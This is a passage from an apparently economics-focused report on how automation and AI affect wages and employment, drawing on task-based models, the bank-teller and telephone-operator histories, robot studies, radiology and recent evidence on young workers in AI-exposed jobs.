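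That favourable long run assumes that savers will supply as much capital as firms want at the old return, and that all workers are interchangeable. Handloom weavers were not interchangeable with building labourers, and many never earned a higher wage. The exact figures also depend on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If tasks are gross complements, firms spend less on a task when it gets cheaper, which leaves more of their spending for the tasks people do. In a review of the evidence, Restrepo finds wide support for displacement but describes the support as qualitative.

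### Capital that triggers automation

The table's last column also assumes that having more capital doesn't change what machines can do. Acemoglu drops this assumption in *Capital and Wages*, and lets the companies that design machines respond to how much capital there is. In one of his examples, output per worker is

y = (1 − θ)k^θ

where k is capital per worker and θ is the degree of automation, which also equals capital's share of income. Designers choose the θ that makes output largest, which turns out to be 1 − 1/ln k. Leaving out a constant, the wage is (1 − θ)²k^θ.

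Suppose capital per worker rises from 3 to 4. If θ stayed at 0.09, the wage would rise from 0.91 to 0.94. But designers respond to the extra capital by raising θ to 0.28. Output per worker grows by about 6 per cent, but labour's share falls from 91 to 72 per cent and the wage drops to 0.77. The wage keeps falling until capital per worker reaches about 7.4 and labour's share is down to half. After that, more capital raises the wage again, because so many tasks are automated that further automation displaces little labour and adds a lot to output.

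Acemoglu gives three conditions for more capital to lower wages. The ordinary benefit to workers of having more equipment must be small, inventors must respond strongly by automating, and the productivity gain from that automation must not be too large. When he uses a CES function with more capital than labour, all three hold if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is high enough.

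The result also requires that the people who choose the technology are not the ones who hire, or that one firm's choice of technology affects other firms. If each firm chose its own technology, workers and machines without affecting other firms, more capital could not lower the wage. Firms that only buy more of the machines already on sale are in roughly this position. Extra capital may lead them to automate further, but the wage will not fall in a competitive economy with constant returns and one kind of worker. In Acemoglu's model, the wage can fall because of what machine makers design when capital is plentiful.

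Wages and capital rose together for most of the twentieth century, which seems to count against the theory. Acemoglu replies with a growth model that includes a second kind of invention, which makes workers more productive. In this model, wages rise in the long run. But if people permanently save a larger share of their income, wages drop below the path they would otherwise have followed. They then grow more slowly, because greater automation has reduced labour's share of income and inventors have less to gain from making workers more productive.

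Acemoglu chose these equations to bring out the effect. He does not estimate how strongly real inventors respond to plentiful capital, which he names as one of the main things still to measure. The theory therefore shows that saving and investment can hurt wages, but it does not show that they have done so.

### New tasks

The model so far has a fixed list of tasks, so the boundary can only move along it. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo also let inventors create new tasks in which people have the advantage. If one of these replaces an old task that machines did, people do 66 of the 100 tasks instead of 65, and labour's share rises.

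Inventors in the model can work on either automation or new tasks. When they automate a lot, labour becomes cheap relative to capital. Further automation is then less profitable and creating new tasks for people is more profitable, so research shifts back towards new tasks. The two kinds of invention can stay in balance indefinitely, unless capital is so cheap in the long run that firms automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, consider new tasks a more powerful counterweight to automation than the productivity gains it brings, because new tasks tend to restore labour's share of income as well as raise pay.

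The best evidence on new tasks comes from "New Frontiers" (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They used the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade. Recent additions include wind turbine technicians and sommeliers. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

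They also compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations. Patents that resembled an occupation's tasks counted as automation, while those that resembled its output counted as augmentation, because they made that output more useful or varied. Occupations with more augmentation gained more new job titles, and demand for their labour grew. Automation reduced demand for labour, and this effect became stronger after 1980, while the benefit from augmentation did not. *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) gives a similar account of the past 30 years, linking the fall in labour's share to faster automation and a slowdown in technology that complements people.

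A new job title isn't always a new task, since employers sometimes rename old work. A larger problem with using this history to predict the effects of AI is that people may not keep their advantage in new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that advantage, and Susskind objects to this kind of assumption throughout the literature. He points out that demand for a new product is demand for the tasks needed to make it, and a machine may be the cheapest way to do those too. Wind turbines created work for technicians because no machine could climb and repair them. If AI can do a new task from the start, the task doesn't add to the work that people do.

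### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers who survived automation. The first cash machine in the United States appeared in 1969. Cash machines did the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and taking deposits, but the number of tellers kept growing for decades.

| Year | Tellers | Cash machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | very few |
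| 1985 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | |
| 2014 | 520,000 | |
| 2025 | 339,200 | |

The figures for 1970 and 2010 come from the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, and those for 1985 and 2002 from Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). The counts may use different definitions, so the smaller changes are unreliable.

Bessen attributes the growth to banks opening more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped to reduce the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable as it shifted from counting cash towards getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them loans and other services. Bessen compares this with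 nineteenth-century weaving, where power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but cheaper cloth sold so well that factories employed more weavers.

His explanation is good, but people often draw too much from it. Cutting the staff of each branch from 20 to 13 while adding 43 per cent more branches leaves about 7 per cent fewer tellers, so the new urban branches did not quite make up for the jobs the machines removed. The table also shows that most of the growth in teller numbers came before cash machines were common. The number of tellers grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1970 to 1985, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1985 to 2002, as the number of machines rose almost sixfold. Banks might well have hired more tellers without the machines. American states and the federal government were also removing restrictions on where banks could open branches,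 which would have added branches even without cash machines.

Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but banking by phone affected tellers differently because it gave customers less reason to visit a branch. A law passed in 2003 let banks exchange images of cheques instead of the paper originals, and within about six years customers could deposit a cheque by photographing it. The software had to read handwriting, one of the tasks that Autor and colleagues had judged in 2003 to be too hard for computers.

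Customers were slow to change their habits. Metro's *Why bank tellers won't become extinct any time soon* cites a 2016 Federal Reserve survey in which 84 per cent of account holders had spoken to a teller in a branch during the past year, while only 38 per cent had used mobile banking. Official forecasters at the time expected the number of tellers to fall by about 8 per cent, to 480,000 in 2024. In 2017 they forecast a fall of around 8 per cent by 2026, but according to Bankrate (2019) a fall of that size took only a year. Yet in October 2019 Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts their number at 339,200 in 2025, about 35 per cent fewer than in 2014.

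In 1995, people had good reason to call cash machines and tellers complements. Banks won customers by opening branches, customers had to visit them, and each branch needed somebody to do what the machine could not. The label depended on how banking worked at the time, not on the teller's job alone. It stopped being accurate when customers no longer needed the branch, even though tellers were as good at their remaining tasks as before.

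Cash machines have changed too. Newer ones can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, which is partly why the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035. Some machines also have a video link, so one teller can serve customers at several branches.

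## Why partial automation can raise wages and full automation lower them

Machines that take over part of a job can make the people who do the rest more valuable. If machines later take over the rest, those people have to compete with the machines on every task. An example with ten tasks shows how wages can rise a lot and then fall back, even though the workers don't change.

### Ten tasks, 100 workers and 900 machines

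Suppose a product needs one unit of each of ten tasks, and there are 100 workers and 900 machines. Each worker can do one unit of any task. Each machine can do one unit of any automated task, but at first no tasks are automated. The workers divide equally among the tasks and make 10 products. An extra worker adds 0.1 of a product, which in a competitive market is also the wage.

Engineers then automate eight of the tasks. The workers move to the other two, 50 to each, and the machines have more than enough capacity for the eight, so output rises to 50 products. An extra worker now adds 0.5 of a product. When engineers automate the last two tasks as well, each of the 1,000 workers and machines can do any task, and together they make 100 products. An extra worker again adds 0.1 of a product, because workers and machines are now interchangeable.

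This version assumes fixed proportions, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. In practice it often can, to some extent. A factory that is short of inspectors, for example, can cut its parts more precisely so that fewer need inspecting. The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how far this is possible. It equals σ, the elasticity between capital and labour, as long as the division of tasks between the two stays the same. If σ is 0.5 and machines can do a fraction a of the tasks, a formula from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, gives

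output = 0.1 / [a²/K + (1−a)²/L]

with K machines and L workers. It holds here until nine tasks are automated, after which output stays at 100.

| Tasks automated | Output, fixed proportions | Extra worker adds | Output, σ = 0.5 | Extra worker adds | Labour share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 36 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 7 | 33 | 0.33 | 69 | 0.43 | 62% |
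| 8 | 50 | 0.50 | 90 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 9 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 10% |

When tasks can partly replace each other, output grows faster, but the wage peaks earlier and lower, at 0.43 with seven tasks automated. Labour's share keeps falling as more tasks are automated, even while the wage is rising.

The wage has already dropped by the ninth task, although people still do the tenth. With nine tasks automated, there are 100 workers for the last task and 100 machines for each of the others, so people are no longer scarcer than machines. (In fixed proportions this is a knife-edge. Adding a worker brings 0.1 of a product, but losing one costs a whole product, so the wage could settle anywhere in between.)

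If all the workers walked out, output would be zero in every row except the last, where the machines alone would make 90 products, so nobody could tell from a total stoppage how close the workers were to the last row.

### When the last step goes

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) finds the same switch within a single complex task. He splits the task into two sub-tasks that are gross complements. In any sub-task that machines can do, people and programmable machines are gross substitutes. If only people can do one of the sub-tasks, adding machines pushes labour's share towards 100 per cent, and growth eventually stalls for lack of people. If machines can do both, adding machines pushes labour's share towards zero, and growth continues.

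The ten-task example shows the same pattern. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the number of machines doubles to 1,800. With eight tasks automated, the wage rises from 0.32 to 0.70 and labour's share from 36 to 53 per cent. With all ten automated, the wage stays at 0.10 and labour's share falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. A σ measured before all tasks are automated therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of adding machines afterwards.

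Growiec illustrates the switch with photography. Kodak employed about 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram had a tiny staff when Facebook bought it for over a billion dollars in 2012. The comparison exaggerates how much labour was replaced, because some of Kodak's work moved to other firms or to customers instead of disappearing. Kodak made film and cameras, while Instagram relies on phones that other companies make and on users who take the pictures themselves.

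### Where the wage peaks

Korinek and Suh show more generally that labour stays scarce until machines can do a fraction K/(K+L) of all tasks, whatever the value of σ. In the example, this threshold is 0.9. Beyond it, people earn the same as machines.

In one of their cases, the wage climbs until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then falls by about 85 per cent. The case assumes ten units of capital for each unit of labour, a σ of 0.2, and a fixed capital stock. Under their formula, the wage peaks at about 6.8 times its starting level, so the fall takes it back to where it was before any automation, even though output has grown elevenfold by then.

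Changing σ to 0.5 makes only a moderate difference. The wage then peaks at 4.7 times its starting level, with 70 per cent of tasks automated, and falls by 79 per cent from that peak. The amount of capital matters more. With equal amounts of capital and labour and σ still at 0.5, the wage peaks at only 1.46 times its starting level, with 29 per cent of tasks automated, and then falls by 31 per cent.

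Real economies have already automated many tasks, so wages would fall a long way if they returned to their old level. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61 per cent of tasks automated and labour receiving 66 per cent of income. In these simulations, the wage floor is about 64 per cent below the initial wage.

Wages can rise while automation is partial and fall as it nears completion. Autor and Kausik in effect place all twelve of the rich countries they studied in the rising phase, although their result depends on how they measure capital.

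### Can investment catch up?

The harshest assumption for workers in these cases is that the capital stock is fixed. If owners respond to automation by building more machines, workers can become scarce again relative to machines. With nine tasks automated and σ at 0.5, doubling the number of machines raises the wage from 0.10 to 0.33, but with all ten automated, adding machines does not raise the wage, however many are added.

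Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large fraction of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages again collapse, but by about year 9 the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow.

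Long-run wage growth depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks compared with how fast capital can grow. In one calibration, capital can eventually grow by 18 per cent a year. If the human share shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 9 per cent, wages grow by 18 per cent, the fastest rate possible. If it shrinks by 15 per cent, wages grow by only 6 per cent, because investment can't keep up. If it shrinks by more than 18 per cent, wages fall to their minimum level and stay there.

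These speeds are calculated with a generous return on investment, since a machine in a fully automated economy is assumed to earn back half its cost every year. With a lower return, capital would grow more slowly, and slower automation would be enough to bring wages down.

Scarce natural resources make workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh give 10 per cent of income to a fixed resource, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even at the slowest pace of automation. If AI speeds up discoveries that make all work more productive, however, the floor under wages rises. The collapse in wages therefore holds for a given state of technology, and wages could later recover even with every task automated. In a model where AI learns from data, Farboodi and colleagues find that once capital can accumulate, growth is explosive in the long run but wages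 stagnate.

### Weak links

Whether any of this matters soon depends on how long people keep some of the bottleneck tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they will slow the whole process down. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now receive a share s of income. Output is then multiplied by

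[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so making its production infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. That gain would be 50 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

The formula leaves out what displaced workers do next. In the ten-task example, the whole gain from automating eight tasks came from workers moving to the other two. If cognitive workers are half the workforce and could do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be nearly 50 per cent. Many office workers would make poor electricians or nurses, at least at first, so the actual gain is probably between the formula's result and that figure.

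Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computers as evidence for their low σ. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. They also estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. That figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated and when, a method they call "heroic".

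Their simulations do let workers move between tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Whether machines can do those last few tasks also determines labour's share of income. If machines can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, labour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, and if they can do everything, it falls to zero. In the slower simulation, however, growth follows almost the same path in both cases for 75 years, so growth figures from that period would be of little use for predicting the outcome.

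### O-ring jobs

Complementary tasks matter within a single job too. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which one bad step can ruin all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe.

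Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. If a job has ten tasks and the worker does each correctly 95 per cent of the time, the whole job comes out right 60 per cent of the time. If a machine does five of the tasks perfectly, this rises to 77 per cent. If the worker also uses the time saved to get each of the other five right 99 per cent of the time, it rises to 95 per cent. The worker may then earn more despite doing half as many tasks, because the remaining tasks are worth more.

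Many forecasts score occupations by the average share of their tasks that AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate job losses when tasks are complements. But they also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve smoothly. A job could therefore seem safe for years and then lose many tasks at once.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result by modelling production as a sequence of steps. AI can do neighbouring steps as a chain, without handing the work back to a person between them. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better, because it lies between two steps that AI already does. Workers who are good at a bottleneck task are less protected if that task interrupts an otherwise automatic process.

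### Why workers might want better machines

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that workers are better off if the machines that take over a task do it far better than people. A machine that is only slightly better than people is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, which can lower wages. A vastly better machine makes the product so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things, which still need workers.

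Farming is his main example. It employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 per cent today, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold. Corn now costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, largely because people still have to process the corn and transport and sell the chips.

In the ten-task example, more productive machines raise the wage only while some tasks are still done by people. With σ at 0.5 and eight tasks automated, making every machine ten times as productive raises the wage from 0.32 to 1.80, but with all ten tasks automated, the wage stays at 0.10.

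Jones accepts this limit. Under full automation, he expects workers to receive a tiny share of income, although very cheap goods might still let them live better than before. He thinks this is a distant prospect, because machines would have to do all physical work too, and people would have to want robots to serve them. He also warns that fast change can be brutal even if workers gain in the end. In England, threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter work, and riots followed in 1830, mostly in areas with few other jobs.

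### Bottlenecks attract inventors

High pay for bottleneck tasks gives inventors a reason to automate them. In the fixed-proportions example, automating the first task adds about 1 product to output, automating the eighth adds 17, and automating the ninth adds 50. Hicks would have expected inventors to respond to this incentive, as they did when handloom weaving became the bottleneck in cotton production.

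This weakens any argument that assumes a fixed list of human tasks, but Jones and Tonetti don't assume one. In their model, rising wages make machines worth using for more tasks, and automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters mostly about speed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to come much earlier. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that even if regulation or a preference for human service protected large parts of the economy, automating the rest could bring huge temporary gains in output.

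A large reward doesn't make a task easy to automate, however. The power loom took about forty years to develop. Inventors also can't remove legal bottlenecks, such as those in much of medicine.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent over the decade. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

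Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI saves them time on reading scans, they spend more time on these other tasks. This fits the O-ring theory, but the figures can't show that AI raised anyone's pay. The population has aged and more Americans have health insurance, so demand for scans would have grown anyway.

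AI can now do much of the reading. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and suggest diagnoses. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News reported that the FDA, the American regulator, had granted a breakthrough device designation, which speeds up its review, to a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In September the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

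Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of its findings are real. Hospitals also can't save the cost of a radiologist while Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. For now, hospitals buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists rather than to replace them, according to a vendor's study in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

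Europe has gone further in breast screening. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vara received certification for AI that can report normal screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist reviewing them. Those exams leave no human task for the AI to complement. Wendie Berg, a breast-imaging specialist, expects that autonomous AI, together with a move to paying breast radiologists by volume, could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" (*Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Radiologists who mainly read screening exams are therefore much more exposed than those who perform procedures.

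The technologists who take scans are among the scarcest workers in imaging. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, put the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage at about 600, with roughly 2,920 employed. They worry that AI is taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. Wu raises a related problem for radiologists, who can't safely hand a task to AI unless they know the task well enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

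A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid profession, but one starting now might expect to work until about 2060 and would depend on payment rules and the limits of AI for much longer.

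## Measured job effects of automatic exchanges, robots and AI

The number of jobs a new machine appears to remove depends on when researchers count them. Even after a firm has replaced its equipment, other employers may take years to create work for the people who would once have filled the lost jobs. Studies of telephone exchanges, industrial robots and generative AI cover different stages of this process, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong.

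### Why the telephone exchange took so long

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. A machine that could do the operator's main task had existed since 1889. Customers turned a dial on the telephone, which sent pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in June 1978.

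AT&T was slow to automate its exchanges even though it had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain the delay partly by the number of other activities that depended on the switchboard. The company had built its prices, billing, accounting and customer service around operators, so the new switches were of little use until it had changed those too. Preparing a single exchange usually took two or three years, although the changeover took only a few minutes. Staff first had to get approval from regulators, hand out dial telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories.

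The other obstacle was that many markets were too small. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. As a city's network grew, calls passed through more operators and each operator had more to learn, so costs rose faster than the number of customers. The main benefit of dial equipment was to slow this rise, so it was valuable in big cities but unprofitable in small towns for decades. About 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930, and 60 per cent by 1940.

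Labour conflict seems to have had little effect on the adoption of dial service. In a comparison of nearly 3,000 cities, those whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, but earlier strikes made no clear difference. A city's population explained far more than unions or strikes did.

### What happened to the operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to follow telephone operators. It concentrates on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched to dial at once, and compares them with cities that kept their operators. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs had made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment, but turnover reached 40 per cent a year, and perhaps one in seven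 white, American-born women born around 1900 had worked as an operator at some time.

Women are hard to trace between censuses because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by using family trees that genealogists had already linked to census entries. They compared each telephone operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and followed up on all of them ten years later.

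Women working as operators when their exchange switched to dial were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later than those in cities without a switch. Operators over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators of all ages who still had jobs were typically in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they would have earned without the switch. Few had found other work in the telephone industry.

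A census taken every ten years cannot show how long the women who lost their jobs as telephone operators were out of work between censuses. A 1933 government survey found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, but many had first been unemployed, and many earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and the share with jobs hardly changed. Among those working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as secretaries and typists rose by about 0.5 points and the share employed as waitresses by 0.8. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, so these young women's occupations paid about 1 per cent less on average.

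The finding that young women's employment held steady is somewhat uncertain. The switch to automatic exchanges removed operator jobs for about 0.7 per cent of all young women, slightly less than the margin of error on their employment rate. The data therefore do not quite rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced, although the growth in other occupations makes this unlikely.

Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had previously employed few secretaries. Dial telephones did little to create these jobs, since the technology raised productivity only slightly. Other employers apparently found uses for young women who could no longer become operators, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks predicts. But the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. Later workers' prospects depended on demand from other employers, and a study of telephone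 exchanges can't show whether that demand would be as strong for workers displaced by another machine.

### Robots in factories

Industrial robots spread across many industries at once, so researchers have to measure their effects less directly. In "Robots and Jobs" (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They used each zone's mix of industries in earlier years, and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe, to predict how many robots the zone would get. This avoids mistaking the effects of a local boom or slump for those of robots.

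"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that, between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a US commuting zone's population in work by about 0.39 percentage points and its wages by about 0.77 per cent, compared with other zones. The estimated national losses are smaller, at about 0.2 points and 0.42 per cent, because robots make goods cheaper, which benefits people in other places. Overall, the paper estimates that robots reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs. The affected places had not fully recovered after seventeen years, which is long enough for a factory to replace most of its machinery and for many people to move or retrain.

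Germany had more robots per worker, and its labour market adjusted differently. Dauth, Findeisen and their co-authors studied the years from 1994 to 2014 in "The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots" (2021). Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Workers already in the plants were more likely to stay, often by taking on new tasks. Most of the harm fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing, and more of them went to university instead of vocational training.

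So automatic exchanges hurt existing workers most, while German robots mostly hurt new entrants. The speed of the change helps explain the difference. A town's switchboard closed overnight, while a German factory could add robots as people retired and find other work for those who stayed. When change is slower than normal staff turnover, an employer can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, and the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired.

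### When the adopter grows and the industry shrinks

Studies of individual firms often find that firms that buy robots hire more people. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots gained about 10 per cent more jobs on average. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French adopters also grew, but that their competitors shrank enough to reduce total employment in the industry.

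An example shows how both can happen. Two firms each employ 100 people to make 100 units of a product. One buys robots, needs 30 per cent fewer workers for each unit, and cuts its price. It takes half of its competitor's sales and also attracts a few new customers.

| | Output before | Workers before | Output after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 100 | 160 | 112 |
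| Competitor | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Industry | 200 | 200 | 210 | 162 |

The industry has lost 38 jobs, but a researcher who compared the two firms might conclude that robots create jobs, because the firm with robots grew by 12 per cent while the other halved. Firms that buy robots also tend to be growing already, so robots would appear to raise employment even if they had no effect. Comparing whole regions avoids these mistakes but misses benefits to people in other regions, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate is smaller than their local one.

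### Why firms keep workers beside cheaper robots

Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, asked what would happen if robots could do everything that production workers do, at a lower running cost. Firms in their model still employ people, but only if demand for the firm's product is unpredictable and robots are also slow and expensive to install or remove.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year whether or not it is in use, and does the work of someone earning $50,000. A plant needs ten robots all year and the work of two more for three months. Two extra robots would cost $60,000, but two people hired for three months would cost $25,000. A person is cheaper for any work that lasts less than 60 per cent of the year. The plant would use only robots if demand were steady or if it could rent them by the month.

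A robot's purchase price is only a small part of the cost of changing a robotic system. A spot-welding system for an American car plant cost about $133,000 in 2014, of which the robot itself was only $33,000. The rest went mainly on programming, installation, and equipment such as safety barriers and sensors. In Fornino and Manera's model, fitted to American robot purchases between 2010 and 2014, even a dramatic fall in robot prices caused only a modest loss of jobs. Making robots easier to install or better at the work threatened many more jobs.

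The surviving jobs in Fornino and Manera's model are unstable, because firms hire people in short bursts when orders rise. Rules that make dismissal expensive can slow the change for a while, but they take away workers' advantage in flexibility and lead to fewer production jobs in the long run. Caballero and Hammour's account of France agrees, but it attributes the loss of jobs to firms' fear of hold-up rather than their desire for staff they can quickly hire and dismiss.

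The model also suggests one way AI could hurt workers more than robots have. A firm can rent an AI service by the minute and stop paying when orders fall. If AI can do the work and fits easily into the firm's procedures, workers lose the advantage in flexibility that kept them employed beside cheaper robots.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Employment figures for generative AI cover a much shorter period, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The most detailed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows employment from then until June 2026, using monthly records for between 3.5 and 5 million people from the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

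Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and there was little difference in pay at any age.

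Records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude show whether they hand it a task or work on the task with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but did not fall consistently in those where they mostly worked with the model. This difference is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several other explanations, including the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the possibility that remote work makes it harder to train beginners. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after allowing for each explanation.

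| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes it. Education explains about half, and the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

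Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, so some later decline was likely anyway. The relative position of young workers in the most exposed jobs peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It was back to that level by late 2022, but then fell another 17 points, which a return to normal can't explain.

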